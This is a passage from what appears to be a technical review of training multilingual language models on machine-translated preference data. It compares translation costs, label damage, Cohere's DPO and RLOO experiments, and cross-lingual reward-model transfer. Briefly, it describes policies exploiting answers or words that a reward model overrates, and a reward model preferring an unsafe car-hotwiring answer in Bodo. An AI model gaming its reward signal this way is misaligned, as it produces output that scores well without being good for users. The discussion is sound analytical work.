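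Other developers use a specialized translation system. *MPO* (2025), a study of safety training, compares preference data translated by three sizes of NLLB, Meta's open translation model for some 200 languages, ranging from 600 million to 3.3 billion parameters. Results for the existing training methods varied considerably with the translator, and their safety behaviour was unstable even on the best translations. The study's own method, which uses the gap between good and bad answers in the model's dominant language as its training signal, was more stable. The choice of translator therefore matters a good deal, at least among translators of this quality, though current large models probably translate better than any of the three.

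### What translation saves

One usable human-labelled pair costs roughly $30, by the last section's estimate. Translating a pair would cost about 9 cents, assuming that a commercial service charges $20 per million characters and that a pair runs to 4,400 characters, as in the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference. For 150,000 pairs, the size of the Hebrew sample, translation would cost about $13,000 and human annotation about $4.5 million. Even if the assumed price per character were ten times higher, translation would cost about 3% as much as annotation.

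This comparison somewhat overstates the savings from translation, because the labels in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4 rather than from people. A developer who accepts a model's labels could also have models write and grade answers directly in Hebrew. Generating and grading new answers would cost more than translating existing ones, but far less than $30 a pair. Translation would still save money over this alternative, but much less, and the saving may not be worth the added errors in a language that current models write well.

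### Labels that no longer hold

*MuRating* (2025), which uses translated comparisons to train a model that rates the quality of web text, gives a sensible reason to keep the English label after translation. It argues that comparisons survive translation better than scores do. If a translator makes both texts a little stiffer, a score of 8 out of 10 may no longer be right for either, but their order stays the same. This argument depends on the translator damaging both texts about equally, which doesn't happen in the slang example in the first section.

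The best evidence on how often labels are wrong after translation comes from the benchmark *M-RewardBench*. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built it by using Google Translate to translate RewardBench, an English test for reward models, into 23 languages. They showed native speakers of three languages a sample of translated prompts, each with its two answers in random order, and asked which answer was better. The table shows how often the native speakers picked the answer the English label marked as correct.

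| Language | Before filtering and corrections | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.1% | 94.2% |
| Indonesian | 86.7% | 95.3% |
| Spanish | 80.0% | 98.0% |

At first, native speakers disagreed with 13% to 20% of the labels. Gureja and colleagues attribute most of this to the annotators, who often preferred a helpful but harmful answer when the benchmark labeled a refusal as better. One Indonesian prompt is a question about what happens if someone deliberately takes a lot of sleeping pills. The answer labeled as better is a refusal to discuss it, and the other is a warning that an overdose can be fatal. A reasonable person could prefer the warning in any language, so disagreement about this example isn't evidence of bad translation.

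Some of the improvement in the second column comes from resolving disagreements, because Gureja and colleagues discussed the disputed cases with the annotators and updated labels before measuring agreement again. They also had no control group of English speakers relabelling the original pairs. If such a group had disagreed 10% of the time, translation would account for only a small part of the 13% to 20%. I would treat that range as a rough upper limit on the share of labels that translation made wrong in these samples. The true figure is probably much lower.

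Translation could make more preference labels wrong in training data than in RewardBench. People had checked RewardBench's English labels, and pairs with checked labels tend to have a clear winner. UltraFeedback's rejected answers are picked at random from the three runners-up, so some must be close enough to the chosen answer for translation to change which one is better. Nobody seems to have published a study in which native speakers relabelled a translated training set.

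Some labels are already wrong in English, and translation copies these too. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses a reward model to score both answers and deletes any pair in which the rejected answer scores higher. The study found this filter important for DPO, although filters for overall quality contributed more. Running it again after translation could catch reversed labels, but this requires a reward model that can judge answers in the target language, which is often what the developer was hoping to build from the data.

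### Tone and politeness

English "you" has to become *du* or *Sie* in German, depending on how well the speakers know each other. If an annotator preferred a warm, casual answer to a stiff one and the translator uses *Sie* in both, much of the warmth disappears, leaving little in the German text to justify the label. The translator can also introduce a difference by using *du* in one answer and *Sie* in the other when the English answers had the same tone, especially when translating them separately. The reward model then learns to prefer one form of address from a label that had nothing to do with it.

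No one appears to have measured how often this kind of damage occurs. Relabelling would catch it only when it changed which answer was preferred. If the two answers have only become more alike, the pair keeps its old label, and a reward model trained on many such pairs learns less about tone than it could have from the English originals.

### Code and formatting

Machine translation can break a program by translating a variable name in one line but not in the next. Okapi's instruction to translate only the comments in code was meant to prevent this, but conventional translation systems don't take such instructions. Gureja and colleagues removed prompts about Excel functions, library documentation and similar topics because machine translation handled them badly.

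Excel formulas are awkward even for a careful translator. The function SUM is called SUMME in German Excel, so a formula that keeps the English name fails there, and translating the name makes it fail in English Excel. If the chosen answer contains the formula and the rejected one only describes which menu to click, the answer labeled as better may no longer work after translation.

### Prompts that belong to English or to America

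Some requests make sense only in English. Gureja and colleagues deleted a request for two rhymes for "moon", for which the preferred answer is "soon" and "loon". Neither word's Spanish translation rhymes with *luna*. They also deleted a request to correct the commas in an English sentence. Altogether, the benchmark shrank by about 4%, from 2,985 pairs to 2,869 per language. These counts include coding prompts, and half of the remaining pairs were reasoning problems, so the share deleted among everyday requests was probably higher. A developer who translates a training set without such a filter keeps pairs like these.

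Prompts about American life are harder to filter because they translate well. A question about how much to pay into a 401(k), the standard American workplace pension, can be translated into flawless Hebrew, and its preference label will still be correct. But the pair is of little use to someone saving for retirement in Israel. A model trained on enough pairs like this may learn to assume American institutions when a user asks about pensions, taxes or schools in Hebrew.

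The usual tests won't reveal whether a model has picked up American assumptions. Both Aya's developers and Dang and colleagues evaluated their models on a set of 200 translated prompts, which were deliberately chosen to avoid questions tied to a particular culture or place. Leaving out such questions makes the test fairer across languages, but it also removes the questions most likely to expose those assumptions.

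### The same pairs in every language

Translating 10,000 English pairs into 26 languages produces 260,000 records that cover only 10,000 requests. Dang and colleagues warn that this repetition can reduce the diversity of preference data. One wrong English label also becomes 26 wrong labels. Okapi avoided part of the problem because a separate model wrote the answers in each language, though all the instructions came from the same English pool.

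A cheap remedy is to translate a different sample into each language. Aya's developers did this with most of their instruction data, drawing up to 3,000 examples at random from each English dataset for each language. The same could be done with preference pairs. Splitting the Hebrew sample's 150,000 pairs among 26 languages would give each language about 5,800 pairs of its own, and would cost about as much as translating the whole sample into one language. The developer would lose the matching pairs across languages, which Lai and colleagues wanted because they make the languages easier to compare. Comparability is a good reason to repeat pairs in a benchmark, but it matters less in a training set.

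## Cohere's 23-language experiment with translated answers as the rejected ones

Dang and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere and its research lab, suspected that translated preference data had held back earlier projects such as Okapi. In their 2024 experiment, they tried to make use of translation by making the translated answer the rejected one in most comparisons.

### How they built the pairs

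Dang and colleagues took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that NVIDIA's team also used. They translated the prompts into 22 other languages with NLLB 3.3B, the largest of the three NLLB translators in the *MPO* study.

Two Cohere models then answered each prompt. Command, which was good mainly at English, answered in English, and the team machine-translated its answer. Command R+, which Cohere had trained for multilingual use, answered directly in the language of the prompt. Cohere's terms forbid training on its models' answers, so the team needed an exception, and an outside developer couldn't repeat the procedure with the same models without one.

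A Cohere reward model, not a person, scored both answers in each pair and marked the higher-scoring one as chosen. The model was strong for its time, ranking fourth on the English test RewardBench. The translated answer lost in 91% of pairs, so, as Dang and colleagues note, the label mostly indicates which answer was the translation.

### What the 91% figure means for training

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, one answer beats another 91% of the time when its reward is higher by ln(0.91/0.09), or about 2.3. A model that simply subtracts 2.3 from the reward of every translated answer, regardless of content, therefore gets 91% of these pairs right. This penalty from real data is very close to the 2.2 in the first section's invented example.

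A reward model that gives both answers an equal chance of winning has an average loss of 0.69 (−ln 0.5). One that gives every direct answer a 91% chance has a loss of 0.30, so penalizing every translated answer is enough to remove more than half the loss. To reduce the loss further, the model has to learn which translated answers won, or at least came close. In a set of 50,000 pairs spread evenly over the 23 languages, translations would win about 4,300, or roughly 200 per language.

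DPO can learn this penalty through a slight, general shift away from translated phrasing. Its implicit reward is the logarithm of how much likelier an answer has become, multiplied by a constant β, which Dang and colleagues set to 0.5. A reward gap of 2.3 therefore requires the direct answer to become about 100 times likelier relative to the translated one. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so if the translated answer has 200 tokens, making each one 2.3% less likely is enough.

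If the aim is to avoid translationese, learning this penalty is partly a success. But every translation in the data came from Command and every direct answer from Command R+, so "write less like a translation" and "write less like Command" fit the labels equally well.

The English pairs could have helped separate the two, because neither answer in them is a translation. If Command lost 80% of the English pairs, the reward gap there would be 1.4, leaving about 0.9 of the 2.3 for translation. If it lost only 60%, the gap would be 0.4, leaving about 1.9. Dang and colleagues don't report what share of the English pairs Command lost. Even with that figure, one would have to assume that Command R+ is as far ahead of Command in Turkish as in English.

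The team also compared the reward model with GPT-4 Turbo, which later judged the results. The reward model and GPT-4 Turbo agreed 87.3% of the time on average when scoring answers from Command and Command R+ to a separate set of prompts. If the team prepared these answers in the same way as the training pairs, that figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Two scorers that each rejected Command's answer in 91% of pairs, with their exceptions chosen independently at random, would still agree on 84% of pairs (0.91² + 0.09²).

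### Only one of the two training methods used the pairs

Dang and colleagues trained Aya 23 8B, an open model that covers the same 23 languages and had no earlier preference training. They compared four sets of training data:

- 50,000 English prompts
- 50,000 prompts in English, German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese, with 10,000 in each
- 50,000 prompts in all 23 languages, about 2,200 in each
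- 230,000 prompts in all 23 languages, 10,000 in each

They trained on each set with two methods. DPO uses the stored pairs, while REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses only the prompts. In RLOO, the policy writes two new answers to each prompt, and the Cohere reward model scores both. Training then makes each answer more or less likely, weighted by its score minus the other's. With scores of 3.0 and 1.5, the first answer gets a weight of +1.5 and the second −1.5.

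The translated answers therefore affected only the DPO models. An RLOO model could still learn to avoid translationese if the reward model scores it lower, but that would be due to the reward model rather than the design of the pairs.

The table gives win and loss rates against the original Aya 23 8B, averaged over the 23 languages. GPT-4 Turbo could also call a tie, so a model can win fewer than half its comparisons and still win more than it loses.

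| Training data | DPO, win / loss | RLOO, win / loss |
|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 | 43.3% / 40.6% | 46.4% / 38.9% |
| Five languages, 50,000 | 43.8% / 39.1% | 54.4% / 35.8% |
| 23 languages, 50,000 | 47.0% / 37.1% | 54.0% / 38.0% |
| 23 languages, 230,000 | 50.2% / 39.0% | 53.4% / 37.0% |

RLOO did better than DPO on every set. Dang and colleagues emphasize its improvement from 46.4% with English alone to 53.4% with all languages. That comparison also increases the number of prompts from 50,000 to 230,000, but the extra prompts don't explain the gain, since RLOO did slightly better with 50,000 prompts across all languages. On the largest set, its results got markedly worse after half a pass through the data. Dang and colleagues suspect that the policy had found answers that the reward model overrates. Such answers may be easier to find in languages where the reward model is weaker.

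Training also improved answers in languages outside the training data, and RLOO, which never used the translated answers, improved them much more than DPO did. After RLOO on English alone, the model won 46.3% and lost 39.3% of comparisons in the other 22 languages. After RLOO on five languages, it won 54.9% and lost 35.5% in the remaining 18. With DPO, it won 42.9% and lost 40.9% after training on English, and won 43.3% and lost 39.5% after training on five languages.

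The DPO results give little evidence that the translated answers helped. The English set contains no translations, while four fifths of the pairs in the five-language set compare a translation with a direct answer. But DPO's lead over the original model increased only from 2.7 points to 4.7. The test repeats the same 200 prompts in each language, so two points could easily be chance. DPO's lead reached 9.9 points with all 23 languages, but that set also trained the model in every language of the test, which might have helped whatever kind of pairs it contained.

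Dang and colleagues also report that their best RLOO model won 72.4% of comparisons with Llama 3 8B. Much of that lead existed before preference training, when the starting model, Aya 23 8B, won 66.6%. In English, the trained model still lost to Llama 3, winning 37.5% of comparisons and losing 59.0%.

### The comparison that is missing

Dang and colleagues trained no model on fully translated pairs, the kind of data they blamed for earlier failures. They also had no multilingual set in which both answers were generated directly in the target language. Every multilingual set combined direct and translated answers in the same way, so the results can't show whether removing translations would help or adding more would hurt.

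The experiment shows that preference training can work in many languages at once. This was in some doubt before 2024, and Dang and colleagues had asked whether the methods or the data were at fault. Their success largely rules out the idea that standard methods can't handle many languages. It doesn't show that translation was the earlier problem, because Okapi differed from their project in several other ways.

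In a direct test, a single model such as Command R+ would write two answers to each prompt in Turkish and two more in English for translation into Turkish. The team could then train one copy of Aya on the pairs written in Turkish and another on the translated pairs, using the same number of prompts and the same reward model to label both sets in Turkish. Training a third copy on pairs with one answer written in Turkish and one translated would show what the contrast between them contributes. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between more multilingual data and better data is hard to isolate.

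Cohere also didn't measure whether the trained models wrote less translationese. It instructed GPT-4 Turbo to prefer answers that were in the right language, addressed the request, made sense, and were grammatical and fluent. A correct answer in slightly foreign-sounding Turkish could meet all of these criteria. Running a classifier like Koppel and Ordan's on a few thousand answers from before and after training would have been a more direct check.

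### Machine-translated test prompts

The 200 translated prompts in the main test may have favoured the trained models. According to *Aya Evaluation Suite*, the published description of the test set, these prompts were translated by NLLB, which belongs to the same family of translation models that produced the training prompts. Preference training may therefore have made the models better at handling NLLB's phrasing. *Aya Evaluation Suite* warns that poor translations can distort results, and recommends also using prompts that people have corrected or written themselves.

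Dang and colleagues followed part of this advice. In Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, they used prompts that professional annotators had corrected. After RLOO on the largest set, the average lead over the original Aya was 16.5 points in those five languages and 16.3 points in the other 17 languages besides English. By this rough check, the uncorrected prompts don't seem to have inflated the results.

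For DPO the same averages are 6.4 and 11.8 points. This gap is larger but not strong evidence. Much of the gap comes from Spanish, where the DPO model lost 50.0% of comparisons and won 39.5%. With 200 prompts per language, a single result can be several points off by chance, and the two groups of languages also differ in other ways.

The test set also includes 250 original prompts each in Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Turkish, written by speakers of those languages. Aya 23 covers all four languages, but Dang and colleagues didn't use these prompts.

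Cohere also tested the models on summarizing BBC news articles in 15 languages, using text that didn't come from NLLB. RLOO did even better on this test, with 70.7% wins and 25.3% losses after training on 50,000 prompts in all 23 languages. DPO's best result was 56.7% wins and 37.5% losses. DPO's summaries were also about 70% longer than the original model's (234 tokens against 138), and GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers when it acts as a judge. RLOO's summaries averaged 171 tokens, so length is a less likely explanation for its larger gain.

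### Human answers against their back-translations

Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) at Apple, a different team from the one behind CARE, tried a cleaner version of the same contrast in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*. They used essays and answers that people had written in Chinese as the chosen answers. They made each rejected answer by having a language model translate the human text into English and back. Both answers then have nearly the same content, so a model can't learn to prefer the chosen one because it is more helpful. The team also discarded pairs whose wording was almost identical or very different.

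They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B on these pairs with DPO. Unlike Dang and colleagues, they measured naturalness directly, by comparing the vocabulary and sentence structures in a large set of model outputs with those in human writing. After training, 15 of the 16 measurements were closer to human writing than before, and one was slightly further away. Most changes were small. The largest was in the sentence structures Llama used when answering questions, whose distance from human writing fell from 12.19 to 9.44.

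One example in the paper is a school essay about a contest in which children clamp table-tennis balls. Before training, Llama ended it with a passive sentence meaning "the winner was announced", which is grammatical in Chinese but rare and overly formal. After training, it wrote that the person who clamped the fastest won.

This experiment still mixes the effect of translation with that of machine wording, because a person wrote the chosen answer and a machine produced the rejected one. Guo, Conia and colleagues partly addressed this by also trying rejected answers that a model had paraphrased without going through English. Back-translation worked consistently better, but only slightly. They attribute the difference to translationese, which is plausible, but its small size also suggests that much of the benefit came from contrasting human with machine wording and would have appeared without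 any translation.

The method is hard to extend because it needs human-written answers in each language. The team found only a few suitable Chinese datasets and none in French. Even the large Aya dataset had just 958 French examples long enough to use. The team also tried having people rate naturalness, but annotators struggled to judge it from individual texts, much as the subjects in Tirkkonen-Condit's study had trouble recognizing translations.

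### Machine translations against their corrections

*CAPO* describes Dang and colleagues as having translated only their prompts, but they also translated answers. The main flaw in their pairs is that the strength of the model that wrote the answer varies along with whether the answer was translated. *CAPO* avoids this by pairing a raw machine translation with a person's correction of it, so both versions come from the same source sentence and the same translator.

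The corrected version is still a translation, however, and the contrast mostly teaches the model to avoid translation errors. In one German pair, the machine left the English word "turncoat" untranslated, and the person replaced it with *Verräter* ("traitor"). The rest of the sentence keeps whatever English structure the machine gave it. In another German pair, the two versions are identical, so the reward difference is always zero and the model learns nothing from it in DPO.

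The *CAPO* researchers also changed the loss, since they wanted training to depend on how clearly a model prefers one answer. With σ for the logistic function and π for the probability that the policy assigns to an answer, their loss is

−log σ( β[log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)] + α · log π(chosen) / log π(rejected) )

The first part resembles DPO without the comparison to the original model. The ratio is new, and they intend it to grow as the preference for the chosen answer becomes clearer. As printed, it shrinks instead, because log-probabilities are negative. If the chosen answer has a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −100, the ratio is 0.5. If the values are swapped, so that the model prefers the rejected answer, the ratio is 2. Their code may define the term differently.

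With α set to 2, as in the paper's experiments, the ratio also adds about 2 inside the logistic function when the two answers are about equally likely, so the loss starts near 0.13 instead of 0.69. *CAPO*'s lower training loss is therefore not good evidence that it learns better than DPO.

Its results on open-ended questions are more informative. GPT-4 Turbo scored answers in seven languages from 1 to 10. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 7.03 before training, 7.09 after DPO on the corrected translations, and 7.40 after training with the new loss. In German, one of the training languages, the score fell from 7.43 to 7.07 with the new loss. With only 80 questions per language, individual scores are uncertain.

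The DPO result is the relevant one for judging the data because it leaves out the new loss, and its gain of 0.06 is close to nothing. But the training was also very light, with one pass through 800 pairs in batches of 16, or 50 updates to the model. A larger set of corrected answers to ordinary requests might help more, though someone would have to pay people to correct them.

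## Reward models trained on translated preferences compared with English ones

A developer training a model in Korean could do without Korean preference data. Most large language models have been trained on some Korean text, so a reward model built from one can score Korean answers even if its preference pairs are all in English. Researchers call this zero-shot transfer, because the reward model is trained without labelled examples in the language it scores. Neither the training pairs nor the answers need translating. Two research teams reported in 2024 that this works, and that it often works better than training the reward model on translated pairs.

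### English pairs against their own translations

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, started with about 86,000 preference pairs from five English datasets. Slightly more than half came from a synthetic collection in which language models wrote the answers and an existing reward model labelled them. The researchers translated all the pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese with X-ALMA, an open translation model, and trained a separate reward model on each version. They also translated RewardBench and used it as the test. A translated test has its own problems, but if anything it should favour the reward models trained on translations.

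The table shows accuracy in percent. In each cell, the first figure is for the reward model trained on translations into the test language, and the second is for the one trained on the English originals.

| Test language | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 / 79.3 | 75.5 / 78.1 | 81.0 / 80.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 / 79.0 | 75.8 / 79.0 | 79.1 / 80.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 / 71.6 | 68.5 / 72.8 | 72.7 / 73.3 |
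| Chinese | 65.6 / 70.2 | 69.4 / 72.2 | 69.6 / 70.7 |
| Average lead for English | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 |

With the two 3-billion-parameter models, training on English pairs gave better results than training on translated pairs in every comparison. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the advantage nearly disappeared, and in Spanish the translated pairs did better. Hong and colleagues report the Qwen scores only in an appendix. Developers often use reward models at least that large. For example, *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training in several languages, used one with 8 billion parameters and also checked it on M-RewardBench.

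Most of the lead for English pairs at 3 billion parameters comes from the reasoning items, where the reward model has to prefer correct code or mathematics to incorrect. Averaged over both models and all four languages, training on English pairs gave scores 11.7 points higher on these items and only 1.5 points higher on the other three categories (ordinary chat, difficult chat and safety). On ordinary chat in Chinese, it gave much worse scores. The Llama trained on English pairs got 54.7% of these items right, when guessing would get 50%, while the Llama trained on Chinese translations got 68.7%. Since programs can check much of mathematics and code without a reward model, the chat items are closer to what developers need preference data for.

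Hong and colleagues then used the reward models to train a policy. Qwen2.5 7B wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, directly in the target language. A reward model picked the best and worst of the four, and the team trained Qwen on these pairs with DPO, keeping everything except the reward model the same. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The English reward model raised the win rate in every language, by as much as 9.3 points in Spanish. It did at least as well as the reward model trained on translated preferences in all four languages, with a tie in Chinese.

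These results seem to vary a good deal between runs. In the preprint, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) reported gains of up to 11.8 points for the English reward model, which at worst trailed the translated one by 1.5 points. The published version averages five runs, so its figures are more reliable. However, its introduction still gives an average gain of 9.5%, which is higher than the largest gain in its results and is probably left over from the preprint.

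### An explanation from the model's internal representations

Hong and colleagues argue that English training disturbs the base model least. A language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, its representation of the text, and a reward model calculates the score from that. They took passages available in all five languages and recorded each reward model's representation of every version. For each passage, they put the five lists into a matrix and calculated its singular values, which measure how much the rows vary along different directions. Their statistic is the largest singular value's share of the total:

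f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

The value of f would be 1 if the five representations were identical, and 0.2 if they had equal length and nothing in common. Training on English kept f closest to its value in the base model. Training on Korean raised it the most, which made the five languages harder to tell apart inside the model. The increase was larger in Llama than in Qwen, and Llama also stood to lose more from training on translated pairs.

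The pattern fits their argument, but it doesn't establish why training on English changes the model less. Only 8% of the text used to train the Llama 3 models was multilingual, so learning from Korean pairs may require bigger changes to the weights. Noisy, badly translated pairs could also require bigger changes, and the measurement would look much the same in either case.

### Reward models trained on people's ratings in each language

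Unlike Hong and colleagues, Wu and colleagues had human judgments of text in each language. For summarization, they used summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, each rated good or bad. For dialogue, they used OpenAssistant's volunteer rankings in English, Spanish and Russian. For each task, they trained one reward model per language and applied each model to all the task's languages.

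They used the reward models for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n, in which the language model writes 64 answers and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. Best-of-n changes no weights, so it tests the reward model without the complications of training. The win rates are against the same language model without a reward model, so 50% means no improvement.

Reward models trained on other languages generally helped, often more than one trained on the target language. In best-of-n summarization, the English reward model beat the same-language one in all five other languages, according to both GPT-4 and PaLM-2-L, a large Google model. In Russian, for example, the English reward model had a win rate of 70.7% and the Russian one 63.6%, with PaLM-2-L as the judge.

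Human judges did not see the same advantage for English. Wu and colleagues collected human judgments for English and Spanish only, with 100 or 250 comparisons per result. The table gives the win rates in Spanish.

| Task in Spanish | English reward model | Spanish reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best-of-n | 67.4% | 69.0% |
| Summaries, reinforcement learning | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| Dialogue, best-of-n | 52.0% | 56.4% |

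None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance. The highest win rate from human judges in the study was 71.4%, for a Spanish reward model choosing English dialogue answers. The English reward model got 67.6% on the same task.

The English reward model also lost its advantage when Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning. Averaged over the five other languages, GPT-4 gave summaries from models trained with the English reward model a win rate of 58.4%, compared with 58.5% for those trained with the same-language reward model. The Vietnamese reward model beat all the others in each of the five remaining languages, including English, although it had been among the worst in best-of-n. Wu and colleagues tried to use the amount of training text, grammar and other features to predict which languages would transfer well, but failed.

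### Translated examples for the imitation stage

A language may also lack the example answers that a model imitates before preference training. Wu and colleagues tested using Google Translate to produce these examples from English ones. In Turkish, best-of-n with an English reward model won 67.2% of comparisons when the examples were original, but only 47.1% when they were translated. Using a reward model to choose the best of 64 answers did not make up for the worse starting point.

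Besides containing translation errors, the translated English examples came from a different mix of news and how-to articles and had a different style of summary. To separate the two effects, Wu and colleagues translated the Turkish examples into English and back, which kept the content and added translation errors. The win rate was then 61.7%. By this estimate, translation lowered the win rate by about 5 points and the mismatch in content lowered it by about 15.

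Translated examples did less harm with reinforcement learning. In Turkish, the win rate was 54.8% with original examples and 59.6% with translated ones. In German, it fell from 55.9% with original examples to 28.8% with translated ones, but Wu and colleagues attribute such drops to settings they hadn't tuned for each language. They still recommend original examples wherever these exist.

### The case for an English reward signal

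A developer with good English pairs and no native ones has several reasons not to translate them. The labels still match the text that annotators read, and there is no risk of translation breaking code or jokes. One reward model can also serve every language, while translation requires a new dataset and reward model for each. The money saved could go into better English data. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) also applies English preferences to other languages, using the implicit rewards of a model trained with DPO.

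Wu and colleagues suggest another reason, that a foreign reward model may be harder to exploit. Suppose a Turkish reward model has learned to overrate answers containing certain Turkish words. A policy writing in Turkish can discover those words and use them constantly. An English reward model may overrate certain English words, but a Turkish policy will rarely write them. To test this idea, Wu and colleagues tried to predict each reward model's scores from word counts alone. Word counts explained 65% of the variation when the reward model was scoring its own language, against 63% when it wasn't. The difference is too small to be strong evidence, but the idea is plausible, particularly for best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of 64 answers and so tends to favor overrated ones.

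This argument leaves out that English pairs contain no Turkish, natural or translated, so they give no information about whether a Turkish sentence sounds like a translation. They leave b, from the first section, as undetermined as fully translated pairs do. Neither team measured translationese in the policies' answers.

### Translation damage or a base model that is best in English

The English lead has two obvious explanations. Translation may have damaged the other versions of the data, in which case a better translator or native annotators would remove the lead. Or the base model may be best at English, and so would learn more from English pairs even if the translations were perfect. Native pairs would then also do worse than English ones, and the remedy would be a base model with more training in the language.

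Hong and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because all their non-English pairs were translations. But one result counts against the simplest version of translation damage, in which training on garbled pairs harms the reward model's judgment in general. The Llama trained on Chinese translations got only 52.6% of the reasoning items right in Chinese, but 86.6% in the original English. The Chinese items were usable, since the English-trained Llama got 79.3% of them right. So the Chinese-trained model could still judge mathematics and code, and whatever it had learned wrongly seems to have affected its scores mainly in languages other than English, especially Chinese.

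A more direct test uses a reward model trained on original judgments in the target language, which Wu and colleagues have for summarization. They also trained reward models on translated ratings. The table compares the three kinds of reward model using best-of-n win rates from PaLM-2-L.

| Ratings used to train the reward model | German | Spanish | Russian | Turkish | Vietnamese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
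| English | 56.4 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 67.2 | 63.1 | 64.7 |
| English, translated into the language | 47.9 | 63.3 | 64.9 | 64.5 | 53.1 | 58.7 |
| Original ratings in the language | 52.3 | 62.4 | 63.6 | 60.4 | 58.0 | 59.3 |

The original ratings in the other languages trail the English ones by 5.4 points, almost as far as the translated ratings do, so translation damage is not the whole explanation. Some of this gap could come from the amount of data, because there were 14,031 English ratings for training and only about 7,700 to 8,700 in each other language. Wu and colleagues also suggest that the English annotators may have been better. Neither difference explains why the translated ratings fell behind, because they were equal in number to the English ones and came from the same annotators.

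Wu and colleagues report that direct transfer beat translation by 58.8% to 57.5% on average, over all 30 combinations of source and target language. About three quarters of that difference comes from the five combinations with English as the source. In the other 25, translating the ratings lowered the average by about 0.4 points. When English was the target, translation raised the average from 49.9% to 51.5%. A base model that learns best from English text would produce this pattern. Translation errors alone would not, because machine translation from English is usually at least as good as translation between, say, Vietnamese and Turkish.

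The evidence leans towards the base-model explanation, at least for this task, but it is weak. It comes from an older 3.7-billion-parameter model, with one model as the judge, and the English lead disappeared under reinforcement learning. The explanation also does not easily account for Russian, which was one of the worst sources for transfer despite being the second most common language in the base model's training text.

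The comparison changes again if the goal is to predict what speakers of a language prefer. On new summaries that people had rated, the same-language reward models were right 70.7% of the time on average over the five languages, and the English one 66.7%. Despite having far fewer ratings to learn from, the same-language models were ahead in every language except Russian, where the English one was slightly better. Some of their lead may come from habits that raters in one language share, such as strictness, which would help on this test without making the summaries better. Even so, the lead is about as large as the one English had on Hong and colleagues' translated benchmark. In dialogue, the English reward model was more accurate by less than a point in Spanish and by a wide margin in Russian, where it had more than eight times as much training data.

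A better experiment would give English and Italian annotators the same instructions, collect the same number of pairs from each, and train a reward model on each set, plus a third on the English pairs translated into Italian and back. If the third model did as well as the one trained on the original English pairs, translation damage could not explain much of the lead. Meta's Community Alignment dataset may already contain enough comparisons from Italy to try this.

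### A contrary result with Reddit answers

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, found that reward models trained on translated preference pairs were more accurate than those trained on English ones. They used Reddit questions with preferred and less preferred answers, from forums on legal advice, science and simple explanations. They translated these into Korean, Thai and Chinese with NLLB and trained reward models based on Gemma 2B. Over the nine combinations of forum and language, average accuracy was 62.0% with English pairs and 65.9% with translated pairs. Translated pairs gave higher accuracy in eight combinations and the same accuracy in one. Training on both gave an average of 67.9%.

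Several differences from Hong and colleagues' experiment could account for the reversal. NLLB translated both the training and test pairs, so a reward model trained on translations was tested on the same kind of phrasing it was trained on. Gemma 2B may also be weaker in Korean and Thai than the models Hong and colleagues used, which would weaken transfer from English. Reddit posts contain little of the code and mathematics that produced most of the English lead.

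Wu and Choudhury also tested a way to improve transfer without labels in the target language. They gave the model labelled English pairs and unlabelled target-language text, and trained a second component, the critic, to distinguish the two languages from the model's internal representations. They also trained the model to make the critic fail, which should help preferences learned in English apply to the other language. Average accuracy was 66.1%, about the same as with translated labels, although the unlabelled text was itself translated.

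Deliberately making languages harder to tell apart improved the reward model here, which seems to conflict with Hong and colleagues' explanation. The two findings may be compatible, since the critic removes differences between languages while the English labels keep good and bad answers apart. But similarity between languages inside a model can't be harmful in itself.

### Languages the base model barely knows

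Both 2024 studies used languages with plenty of digital text, and Wu and colleagues warn that the results might differ for other languages. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested two existing reward models on Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, four Indian languages with much less digital text, using three English preference datasets that were translated and then checked by hand. The reward models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, averaged 52.7% accuracy across the datasets and languages, compared with 50% for guessing. On Santali safety questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored only 43.8%, which means it preferred the unsafe answer more often than the safe one.

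One of the questions asks how to hotwire a car. In English and Hindi, the reward model scored the safe answer higher. In Bodo, it scored the unsafe answer higher (−2.45, against −3.64 for the safe one), so a policy trained on these scores would learn to give the unsafe answer.

Ghosal and colleagues improved the scores without retraining the reward models. They trained a retrieval system to choose examples of good and bad answers in better-resourced Indian languages, such as Hindi and Bengali, and supplied these examples alongside each answer. Accuracy on the Santali safety questions rose from 43.8% to 67.9%, so the reward model would still get about one pair in three wrong.

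*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) found a similar limit in reinforcement learning for reasoning, which doesn't use preference pairs. Across nine base models, training in one language generally improved reasoning in others, and English was often not the best language to train in. For two Qwen models, Bengali transferred best to Chinese. Swahili and Telugu gained less from training in other languages and more from training on their own data.

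For Bodo or Santali, an English reward model is a poor substitute for data in the language, but translated pairs may not be much better. Ghosal and colleagues didn't train a reward model on their translated pairs, so their work doesn't show whether such pairs help. A base model that can barely read Bodo might learn little from them, and most developers would have to use uncorrected machine translations.

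## Judge models trained on translated feedback, and the translated benchmarks that score them

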